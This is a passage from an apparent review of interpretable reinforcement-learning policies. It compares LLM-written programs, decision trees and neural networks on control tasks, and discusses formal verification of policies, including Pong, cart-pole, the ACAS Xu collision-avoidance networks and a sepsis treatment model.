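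Reading the source code helped the agent less than the paper's title suggests. Without it, the same agent averaged 291 on the lunar lander, and on most other tasks it did about as well as it did with the code. This matters for medicine and aviation, where no source code describes the patient or the weather exactly. When the agent had the source code but had to work from recorded data, without trying out its programs, the results depended on the task. On average it beat every learning method in the comparison on mazes and a set of kitchen tasks, but it fell behind on tasks that require precise movements. On simulated walking and running robots, its policies averaged 60 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, while the best learning method averaged 81.

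The programs could also be brittle. In a task that required finding a key and opening a door, success fell from 100% to zero when the visible area shrank from 7 by 7 squares to 5 by 5, because the code assumed the old format. The agent restored success to 100% with one revision, made without further play.

Other comparisons with PPO are closer. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved a 59-line program for the lunar lander by having a language model modify and combine earlier programs. The program succeeded in 70% of episodes and PPO in 60%, but the program's average return was lower, at 144 against 214. They scored each program on ten episodes, and if the success rates also come from ten episodes, the difference is one landing. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* adds pictures of the policy's behaviour to the prompt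 to show the model how the policy failed. On unseen tracks in a car-racing task, this raised the score from 79 to 96, slightly above PPO's 95.

Programs may have their clearest advantage where rewards are rare. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), PPO did better than programs on average across a set of small games but failed at Dodgeball. A player earns a reward only after picking up a ball, throwing it and hitting a moving target, which random actions almost never achieve. The programs are written in a language with terms for the ball and the target, so the search tries policies that use both from the start.

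### Whether the code is readable

A person can work through the Pong rule by hand, as well as the excerpt that Guo and colleagues print from their lunar lander program. The excerpt has separate rules for high, middle and low altitude and uses only thresholds, so it could also be drawn as a decision tree.

In the HalfCheetah controller, by contrast, the force from each of the six motors depends on all 14 features, which makes 84 weights. The features have sensible names, but they hardly reduce the arithmetic, since a linear policy on the robot's 17 raw measurements would have 102 weights. An operator could calculate one force by hand but would struggle to predict what the robot will do next.

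Short programs can also be hard to understand. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) also had a language model write the structure of each policy while an optimizer tuned the numbers. Tuning nearly tripled the score of a four-legged robot, from 62 to 181, and every final policy is under 35 lines long. But the policy for catching a ball in a cup tests whether a distance is greater than −12.071, which is always true. The four-legged robot's policy consists mainly of three lists of 12 joint settings, and nothing in it explains why any number has the value it does. One list has the comment "Adjust actions for better stability". The language model writes such comments, and they have no effect on the robot, so they are closer to post-hoc explanations than to part of the policy.

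A program can even contain an opaque model. Given recorded HalfCheetah data, the agent of Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote a policy that uses kernel regression, which compares the current state with stored examples and adds up their weighted influence. The code is readable, but its decisions depend on the stored data. Designers can limit the size of programs, as they do with trees. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) caps program depth at four to keep its programs interpretable, but notes that deeper programs can perform better.

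### Readable rules that choose among neural skills

Another approach keeps the rule short by leaving the details to neural networks. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, train a separate network for each of several skills and use a readable rule to choose between them at every step. For Seaquest, the submarine game in which an ordinary network learned to shoot enemies instead of rescuing divers, the rule is:

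```
oxygen low, or all divers collected?   yes -> surface
enemy close by?                        yes -> fight enemies
diver available?                       yes -> rescue divers

no  -> fight enemies
```

Each skill has its own reward, separate from the game's score, so the rescue network learns to rescue divers. A language model drafts the rule and the rewards from the game's manual, and a person checks and corrects them. The resulting policies rescued more divers and scored more points than ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

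An earlier system that used logical rules to choose every movement in Seaquest needed 16 rules with 46 conditions, and about 24 checks per decision. The new rule has four conditions and needs about three checks per decision. This comparison makes the hybrid look simpler than it is, because the count leaves out the networks that now handle most of the task.

A person can check that the submarine will always choose to surface when oxygen is low, and look up what level counts as low. The reward for surfacing is also readable, but it describes what the network was trained to do, which may differ from what the network does. The rule doesn't guarantee that the submarine reaches the surface in time or avoids a shark on the way. Designers would have to test each skill separately or prove properties of it.

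Emunds and colleagues also tried a looser version in which several conditions can hold at once and a network chooses among the permitted skills, so the rule shows only which skills are ruled out. Even the strict version would not help a pilot who has to take over manually, because the steps the pilot would need are inside the networks. The strict version could suit a supervisor who gives orders such as "surface" and leaves the steering to someone else.

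## How large the performance gap is and where it comes from

Published scores for single methods cannot be combined into one estimate of the performance gap because papers use different tasks, teachers and tree sizes. Kohler and colleagues ran the broadest common test in their 2025 paper on distilling policies into programs. They found almost no gap on simple control tasks and a clear one on simulated robots and Atari games.

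### About 40,000 copied policies

The team took neural networks that others had already trained and copied each into 15 kinds of simpler model from four families: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. Repeating this with different copying methods and amounts of data gave roughly 35,000 policies for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and 400 for Atari games. The Atari policies received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. The team ran each policy for 100 episodes and normalized its average return against that of the network it copied.

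The copies almost always matched their teachers on classic control, but on MuJoCo and Atari even the best copying method produced policies that scored far below the teachers on average. Small networks tended to do best on classic control and trees on Atari. Trees were the best choice for Pong, for example, but no kind of model solved Seaquest, where the list of objects contains 180 numbers. No kind of model offered the best balance of readability and return on every task, and a more readable policy sometimes earned a higher return than a less readable one.

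The averages for robots and Atari include every kind of model, even the small networks, so they do not isolate the return lost by making a policy readable. Small networks are still opaque, so when one earns a lower return than its teacher, the loss comes from the copying or from the network's size. The Atari results also come from only 400 policies.

### What running time and program size leave out

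Kohler and colleagues' two stand-ins for readability, running time and program size, depend on rewriting every policy as plain code. Otherwise, a single line that calls a stored model could hide either a short formula or thousands of weights. Their example is a linear policy for mountain car, a task in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. From the position p and velocity v, the program calculates three scores:

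left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.01 gets scores of −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the engine pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the engine pushes left. At this position, the engine switches between right and left at a velocity of about −0.009, which a tree could express as a single test on v.

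Running time makes formulas look easier to follow, relative to trees, than they are, because a processor multiplies two numbers almost as fast as it compares them and a person does not. Program size treats code as less readable when "v" is replaced with "velocity", because the code becomes longer. Neither measure accounts for whether a feature means anything to the reader. Kohler and colleagues point out that their rankings agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. This agreement supports the order of the model types, but it does not show that an operator could use any of the 40,000 policies.

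### What a small tree cannot express

A readable policy, such as a small decision tree, can earn less reward than a neural network for three reasons. The tree may be too small to express a good policy, training may fail to find a good small tree even though one exists, or the input may be pixels or signals that someone must first turn into named features. The remedy depends on the cause, because better training cannot help a tree that is too small, and a larger tree cannot help if its features have no meaning.

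A simple case shows how size becomes a limit. Suppose the right action is "up" when y is greater than x and "down" otherwise, with both measurements spread evenly between 0 and 1. The boundary is a diagonal across a unit square. An ordinary tree, which tests one measurement at a time, has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If the staircase has n equal steps centred on the line, each step puts two small triangles on the wrong side. Their short sides are 1/(2n) long, so each has an area of 1/(8n²), and together they cover

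2n × 1/(8n²) = 1/(4n)

of the square. An error of 1% therefore takes 25 steps. Each step needs one leaf above it and one below, which makes about 50 leaves, and halving the error doubles that number. An oblique tree needs only one test, whether y − x is greater than 0, and makes no errors.

The number of leaves a decision tree needs rises quickly with the number of measurements. If the rule is "z is greater than the average of x and y", a regular grid over x and y with n steps in each direction has an error of 1/(6n). Reducing the error to 1% takes 17 steps in each direction, which makes 289 cells with two leaves each, or 578 leaves.

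An error of 1% may barely reduce performance, because the two actions are often about equally good near the boundary. The loss tends to be larger where actions have to vary smoothly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* notes that a tree, unlike the network it copies, cannot hold a pole exactly upright, and so measures how far the pole swings. Ringer and Tokic found large gaps on two robots with six joints, even with 1,024 leaves. On mountain car, by contrast, their trees stopped growing at 340 leaves when allowed 2,048, presumably because further splits would not have improved the copy. A tree can also perform adequately despite a large gap. The Walker2d tree earned less than half its teacher's return but exceeded the 1,500 that Ringer and Tokic take as a sign of steady walking.

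In a bachelor's thesis, *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) varied tree size more systematically. The trees learned from recordings of three simulated robots. Compact trees lost a lot of return, and those large enough to compete were too large for a person to audit. The comparison was with an ensemble of 1,000 trees, not a neural network. CART built all the single trees, so some of the loss may come from its greedy choice of questions and not from the size limit.

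### Optimal policies for mazes

For one family of tasks, a proof shows that a short path through a tree is enough for the best possible policy. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider mazes with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions. They prove that some optimal policy is a tree with a depth of order

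log k + 2^d

if each test may use a linear formula. The number of positions in the maze can be infinite.

In two dimensions, the construction extends the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either inside an obstacle or free of obstacles. From any point in a free rectangle, at least one shortest route to the goal passes through one of the rectangle's corners. The route then runs from corner to corner, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can calculate every corner's distance to the goal in advance. The tree finds the current rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones. It then adds the distance to each corner of the rectangle to that corner's distance to the goal, and chooses the corner with the lowest total.

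With ten obstacles there are up to 21 lines in each direction, which form up to 22 × 22 = 484 rectangles. Finding the right rectangle takes at most ten tests and choosing among its four corners takes three, so about 13 tests lead to an optimal move. But the whole tree has hundreds of leaves, so someone could follow one decision without understanding the policy. Kohler and colleagues object that the maze paper calls its trees interpretable without measuring whether they are. The term 2^d is also only 4 on a floor plan but reaches 1,024 in ten dimensions. The theorem therefore rules out a trade-off between performance and interpretability only for mazes with few dimensions, and only if interpretability means being able to follow single decisions. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether good readable policies exist for games such as Go, where nobody has found one.

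### Good small trees that training misses

If a solver can prove which small tree is best, the loss from the size limit can be separated from the loss in training. Vos and Verwer obtained such proofs for seven of the 13 small problems on which they tested OMDT. The table compares these trees with the ones that VIPER produced, and a score of 1 again stands for the best policy of any size:

| Task | Best small tree | VIPER tree | Lost to the size limit | Lost in training |
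|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Slippery ice, 4 by 4 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Slippery ice, 8 by 8 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Traffic lights | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stock management | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Navigation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The size limit never lowered the score by more than 0.05, while the training method lowered it by up to 0.66. Even on a grid of 16 squares, where the solver proved its tree optimal in two seconds, VIPER's tree fell short of the possible score by more than a quarter. Someone who saw only VIPER's results would have blamed small trees for a loss that came mostly from the training method.

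However, these are only the tasks the solver could finish, and the largest has 533 states. The size limit may reduce performance more on the other six. *SPOT* estimates that this exact method is practical up to roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states, far too few for a running robot. The exhaustive search in *In Search of Trees* needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities, but the simulator must be deterministic and the search considers only a fixed set of thresholds.

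On larger tasks the evidence is indirect. If a better training method raises the return of trees of the same size, the earlier trees had not reached their limit. For example, *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees (2025)* compares trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes, copied from a network that controls a heat pump. Some were trained with all their nodes from the start, which made training unstable. Others grew step by step, adding nodes only in some branches. Once the trees had enough nodes, those grown step by step came closer to the network during a two-week test. SYMPOL's lead over other small trees, which *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* also reports, suggests that those trees had not reached their limit either. Deep reinforcement learning can itself fall short, as Kohler and colleagues showed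 in 2023 on toy problems where they already knew the best tree.

### Pixels and signals without names

Deep reinforcement learning became famous for playing Atari games from the screen image alone. Most readable policies for the same games are given a list of objects, so comparing their scores with those of a network that learned from pixels understates how hard the network is to replace.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) built trees without such a list. A neural network compresses four screen images into 16 numbers, and the tree tests those numbers. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the networks they copied. In Road Runner, they earned 99% and 103% of the returns of the networks they copied. So neither the size of the image nor the number of actions prevented a tree from performing well.

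The first test in one of the Ms. Pac-Man trees is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. In the worked example its value is 6.81, and two more tests, on features 7 and 11, lead to action 7. These steps are easy to follow, but nobody can tell from them whether Ms. Pac-Man is fleeing a ghost or chasing a fruit. Qian and colleagues recognise this problem and list making the features meaningful as future work. The printed trees are also pruned versions of the ones used to obtain the scores.

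A decision tree can copy its teacher poorly even when its inputs are named features. On lunar lander, where the inputs are physical quantities such as velocity and angle, one tree kept 82% of its teacher's return, but a second tree, trained on a different teacher, kept only 46%. The second tree chose the same action as its teacher in 78% of states. A logistic regression matched that teacher in only 73% of states but achieved about four times the tree's return.

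This problem is smaller in some of the work operators do, because an altimeter or a blood test, unlike a camera or a radar, already gives a named quantity.

### Choosing concepts for a policy

One remedy is to train a network to detect concepts, meaning yes-or-no statements such as "the ball is moving left", and to let the policy use only those. A person can then correct any concept the network gets wrong. Designers usually choose the concepts by trial and error. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate the choice from a list of candidates in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*.

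Their method treats a concept as useful if it separates states in which the actions have different consequences. The difference between two states s and s′ is

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

with the maximum taken over the actions a. The method looks for a small set of concepts that leaves only similar states looking alike. In the earlier example of the delivery robot, "Are there stairs ahead?" fails to separate smooth floors from rough ones when there are no stairs. Their Q-values differ by at most 6. "Is the floor rough?" fails to separate a smooth floor with stairs ahead from one without, and there the value of driving fast differs by 50. If only one concept is allowed, the method picks the stairs.

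If ε is the largest difference left between states that look alike, the best policy based on the concepts loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy overall. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this is 20,000ε, so the guarantee says little unless ε is close to zero.

Raman and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, letting it keep a quarter of the candidate concepts. When the program was given every concept's true value, the method beat random choice and two simpler selection rules on four tasks. It scored 44% higher than the best alternative in an insulin-dosing simulator but did poorly on Pong. Detecting the concepts from images mattered as much as choosing them. On a scale of 0 to 100, cart-pole policies scored at most 43 when the detectors were 85% accurate, compared with 77 when they used three concepts and the detectors were 95% accurate.

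The policy that turns the concepts into actions is still a neural network. With only three concepts this hardly matters, because there are eight combinations and the whole policy fits in an eight-row table. For Pong, a quarter of the 228 candidates is 57 concepts, far too many for a table. Somebody also had to write the candidates, including thresholds such as a velocity of −1, so the method reduces the designer's work but doesn't eliminate it.

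### Drone racing

Simulated robots are only a rough guide to physical machines, where deep reinforcement learning has set the standard in some fast control tasks. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, describes MonoRace, a drone system from Delft University of Technology that beat three former human world champions in a major race in Abu Dhabi in 2025. According to 张 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper report *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, the organisers supplied the drones and the course, and the drone reached 100 km/h.

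MonoRace recognises the gates with a single forward-facing camera. It combines these detections with motion-sensor readings and a model of the drone to estimate the drone's position and movement. A small network trained by reinforcement learning then sends commands straight to the motors, 500 times a second. The system already produces named quantities such as position, so the hard part for a readable policy would probably be expressing smooth, rapid motor control. A readable controller would be useful to engineers before or after a flight, but no operator could follow 500 decisions a second during it.

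In a 2023 study in *Science Robotics*, Yunlong Song and colleagues raced a learned network against optimal control, an engineering method that calculates commands from an explicit model of the drone. The network won, and they attributed this mainly to a better objective. Optimal control planned a path and then tried to follow it, whereas the network was rewarded for getting through the gates quickly. In principle, a tree or program could be trained on the same objective and gain the same advantage. But a person cannot work through optimal control by hand either, so the study does not measure how much performance is lost by making a procedure readable.

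### Air combat

In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, a deep reinforcement learning program from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. The conditions favoured the program, which received exact information about its opponent's position and often won with head-on gun attacks that pilots' training rules forbid.

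DARPA and the US Air Force later moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can carry experimental control software. Programs trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022. In 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within about 2,000 feet of it. The safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights. The Air Force did not say who won, so the flights show that such software can control a fighter at close quarters but not how well it fights.

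Readable or partly readable policies have also controlled aircraft in simulated air combat. Nick Ernest and colleagues described one such policy, ALPHA, in 2016. It uses fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "the target is close" can be partly true. After an evolutionary search tuned the rules, ALPHA repeatedly beat a retired Air Force colonel in a simulator. Its fights involved missiles and several aircraft, while Heron's program fought one opponent with guns, so the two results cannot be compared. Behaviour trees, which try actions in a fixed order of priority until one succeeds, often control the scripted opponents in simulators. A network's victory over such an opponent is weak evidence about readable policies if designers put far more effort into training the network than into tuning the script.

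None of these races and fights was designed to compare a readable policy with a network under equal conditions, with the same inputs, vehicle and opponents and comparable time for training and tuning. They show how well a readable policy would have to perform, but they do not measure how far short it would fall.

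## Proving that a policy is safe

A policy can earn a high average return and still make a disastrous mistake in a state that the test episodes never reached. In formal verification, a program either proves that the policy has a stated property in every state covered or finds a counterexample, a state in which the property fails. The program must be able to analyse the policy, but nobody has to understand it. Decision trees suit both people and programs, although a person needs a small tree with meaningful features, while a program can analyse thousands of leaves if the tests are simple.

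### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

In an ordinary decision tree, every test on the way to a leaf sets an upper or lower limit on one measurement, so each leaf covers a box of states. The policy takes the same action everywhere in the box. A program can therefore go through the leaves one at a time and look for the worst state in each.

Suppose that an invented drone must never fly lower than 30 metres. Once a second, this tree decides how far it moves up or down:

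```
height below 32 m?              yes -> climb 2 m
target lower than the drone?    no  -> hold
height below 33 m?              yes -> hold

no  -> descend 3 m
```

In the same second, a gust can push the drone up or down by as much as 1 metre. If the drone starts at a permitted height, the worst cases are:

| Leaf | Heights covered | Lowest height a second later |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 30 to 32 m | 30 + 2 − 1 = 31 m |
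| Hold, target not lower | 32 m and above | 32 − 1 = 31 m |
| Hold, target lower | 32 to 33 m | 32 − 1 = 31 m |
| Descend | 33 m and above | 33 − 3 − 1 = 29 m |

The last leaf fails if a drone at 33 metres descends towards its target and meets a strong downward gust, a combination that test flights could easily miss. Raising the last threshold from 33 to 34 metres fixes the tree, because the lowest height that leaf can lead to is then exactly 30 metres. Every leaf now leads from one permitted height to another, so the drone never drops below the limit, however long it flies.

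When the proof has to cover just one step, as here, the work grows only in proportion to the number of leaves. If a property concerns the situation many steps later, the program has to track which leaf applies at each step, and the number of combinations can multiply with every additional step.

### The toy Pong tree and its counterexample

Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER, which copies a network into a decision tree, largely to make such proofs possible. Their toy version of Pong has a paddle at the bottom of a field 30 units wide and 20 high, with walls on the other three sides and no opponent. They wanted to prove that a 31-node tree never misses the ball.

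The game can go on forever, so the proof is limited to showing that a ball moving down from the upper half always bounces back up within 40 steps. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so 40 steps are enough for a trip down and up again. If this property holds, the tree never loses. The ball's motion and the tree are both piecewise linear, so the property can be written as a long formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Z3, a general-purpose solver, then searches for values that satisfy the inequalities and describe a lost ball.

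Z3 found losing starts near the edge of the screen, where the paddle can swing back and forth and miss the ball. Fifty perfect test games had not revealed this failure. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix it either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region, or by keeping the tree and lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved that no losing start remained. Each check took less than five seconds.

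Lengthening the paddle changes the game but not the policy. A designer can sometimes change a machine instead of its policy, for example by fitting a stronger motor, but a doctor cannot do this with a patient. The original neural network did not lose from the starting position that Z3 found, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it would lose from others.

### Safety and stability for cart-pole

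Bastani and colleagues also proved that a tree with a single test keeps the pole from leaning too far while the cart moves right. The proof took 1.5 seconds, but it covers only the first ten steps and replaces the real physics with a linear approximation. In the standard version of the task, ten steps last a fifth of a second, which is about how long a policy that always pushes the cart to one side takes to fail. The proof therefore rules out gross errors but not failures that develop slowly.

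Stability is a stronger property, requiring the pole and cart to settle at the target position rather than merely stay within limits. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, although the tree earned the full return of 200. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another tree to imitate a different teacher, a controller calculated from a model of the physics. This tree has one test, and each of its two leaves contains a linear formula for the force.

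The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It has to be zero at the target, positive everywhere else in some region, and falling along every possible motion. If a policy makes x change at the rate −x, for example, V = x² will do, because it changes at the rate

2x × (−x) = −2x²

which is negative everywhere except at the target. For cart-pole, a solver needed 3.9 seconds to find a suitable region. It includes every state in which all four measurements are within 0.03 of zero, so the pole may lean by up to 1.7 degrees.

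This proof also relies on an approximation of the physics, but its degree-five polynomial is a closer one. The proof covers only states in the leaf that contains the upright position, where the policy is a single linear formula. The result is therefore mainly evidence for something control engineers already knew, that linear formulas are easy to check.

### Why networks are harder to check

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. When every unit's state (on or off) is known, the network reduces to one linear formula, which is easy to check. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, whereas a decision tree with 300 leaves has only 300 boxes to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple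 properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Most cases are easier than the worst one. Suppose an invented network with two units calculates

max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

for x between −1 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate puts the total at no more than 2, which is too loose. The program then splits the problem at x = 0. On either side one unit is off, so the total is at most 1 and the property holds. Current tools work the same way on a larger scale. They calculate rough limits for every unit and split only where the limits are too loose.

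Bastani and colleagues compared how long it takes to verify tree and network policies for the Atari version of Pong. For each of five states, they calculated how far the measurements could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for a tree with 769 nodes. For a network, Katz and colleagues' program Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Faster tools have since replaced Reluplex, so the difference is probably smaller today.

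### ACAS Xu and its compressed table

Aviation researchers have studied this problem on ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of an impending mid-air collision and advise how to avoid it. Its designers model encounters between aircraft as a decision process with probabilities and penalties. A computer solves this process in advance and produces a table that scores every action in every state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and recommends the action with the best score.

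*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) covers the horizontal advice of ACAS Xu, the version for drones. The system's state has seven variables: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The possible advice is "clear of conflict" or a left or right turn, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

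The full table was hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out where neighbouring scores were similar left 120 million states and 600 million scores, or just over 2 gigabytes. This was still too large for the older computers already certified for aircraft. About 120 megabytes would have been acceptable on those, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of states, while a 2.4-megabyte neural network did so in 2%. Choosing the network did not sacrifice readability, because a 100-megabyte tree is also too large for a person to read.

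A single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce its advice. The team therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Only one network runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. The first set was less safe than the table, so the team changed the training. In ten million simulated encounters, the final set had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000 and the table had 1.47. The networks reversed the direction of their advice in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

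### What Reluplex proved

Even ten million simulations leave gaps between the tested states. Katz and colleagues therefore used Reluplex to check ten properties of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLUs. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It temporarily allows mismatches between the ReLUs' inputs and outputs, then repairs them one by one. It considers a ReLU's "on" and "off" cases separately only if five repairs haven't resolved its mismatch. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs this way was often enough to determine the rest.

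These are seven of the ten properties:

| Situation and required advice | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, slower and moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
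| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: the same turn or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property failed in 35 of the 36 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the intruder is distant and slow. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

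The verbal descriptions also sound broader than the proofs. "Straight ahead and approaching" means between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of the drone's course, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more, so the proof does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer.

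Most importantly, these properties cover only single pieces of advice. Proving that two aircraft avoid each other when a drone follows the advice for a minute would also require a model of how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and others, who analysed the table version of ACAS X to identify situations in which collisions cannot occur.

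### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verification tools, which compete every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 rules allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, though some of these problems had originally taken days.

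The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of those and found a counterexample in the rest. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

A safety proof for a controller usually has to cover the whole range of states. The competition's problems of this kind involve networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and states described by two to six numbers. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but its size exaggerates what the tools can prove about policies. The problems for that network are about whether small changes to the pixels of one image can change its label. Even proofs about single images can be slow. The winning tool failed to finish 5% of 60,000 problems from six image classifiers when it had 1,000 seconds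 for each.

Verification tools can also be wrong. The organisers recorded incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools, including 94 from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Part of the difficulty is that most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on a computer that rounds, so a result very close to the limit may differ between machines. One solution would be to require each tool to produce a proof that a simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal.

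### Collision avoidance in service

The compressed networks are research prototypes, and there is no public sign that any aircraft in service uses them. Katz and colleagues noted in 2017 that all large commercial aircraft had to carry TCAS, an older system. The standards body RTCA has since published standards for the airliner version of ACAS X (2018) and for ACAS Xu (2020), and both are based on tables. EASA's proposed rules do not require readable models, so proofs, along with tests and evidence about the data, could in principle support an application to use a compressed network.

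An engineer can look up any entry in the table, but nobody can read the policy as a whole, because its 600 million scores have no more visible pattern than a network's weights. Certification therefore depended on simulation and analysis long before anyone proposed a network.

### Exact trees from dtControl

The networks differ from their table in some states, so anything proved about the table has to be proved again for the networks. The program dtControl avoids this by converting a controller into a decision tree that keeps the controller's guarantees. Pranav Ashok and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and extended it in *dtControl 2.0* (2021).

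One method starts from a controller that another program has calculated and proved correct, typically a table of the permitted actions in each state. It then grows a tree as CART does, but keeps splitting until all the states in each leaf share at least one permitted action. The tree chooses a permitted action in every state of the table, so the original proof still applies. VIPER instead accepts some disagreement with the policy it imitates in return for a smaller tree, then constructs a new proof for that tree.

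The tree's size depends on the controller. If the table permits several actions in most states, dtControl can choose actions that make large boxes, and the tree may be small enough to print on a page. If the right action changes often from state to state, an exact tree has to reproduce every change, and some trees in the team's tests had many thousands of nodes. Such a tree uses less memory than the table but is no easier for an operator to follow.

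### COOL-MC and a sepsis policy

If a task has a limited number of states, a program can check a network without analysing its weights. COOL-MC finds the action the policy takes in each state the policy can reach, and keeps only the transitions that follow from those actions. The result is a Markov chain, in which every next state has a known probability and no choices are left. A second program, Storm, then calculates the exact probability of any specified event.

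Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, gives a miniature example. Treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7, from which the patient survives with probability 0.8. The overall probability of survival is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

Gross applied the same calculation to a 717-state model of intensive care for sepsis, based on the records of about 17,000 patients. The policy, a network with four layers of 512 neurons, chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Storm calculated a survival probability of 0.8751, which is the highest any policy can achieve in the model. The lowest is 0.633. The match with the optimum is expected, because the network first learned from the model's optimal policy, and a safety mechanism then replaced any suboptimal action during further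 training.

The calculation can also find limits that apply to every policy. In this model, no treatment can reduce the probability of severe organ dysfunction below 44%. For the trained policy, Gross found that 22% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or blood-pressure drugs, and 54% at some point receive the maximum dose of fluids without blood-pressure drugs.

Because the proof of optimal survival did not show how the network makes its choices, Gross removed or shuffled its inputs one at a time. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93% of states. The policy may mostly be continuing or adjusting the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This works in the model because the last dose is closely enough related to the patient's condition, but that might not hold in a hospital with different treatment habits.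 The asthma rule similarly depended on how hospitals treated asthma.

### How proofs depend on the model and the property

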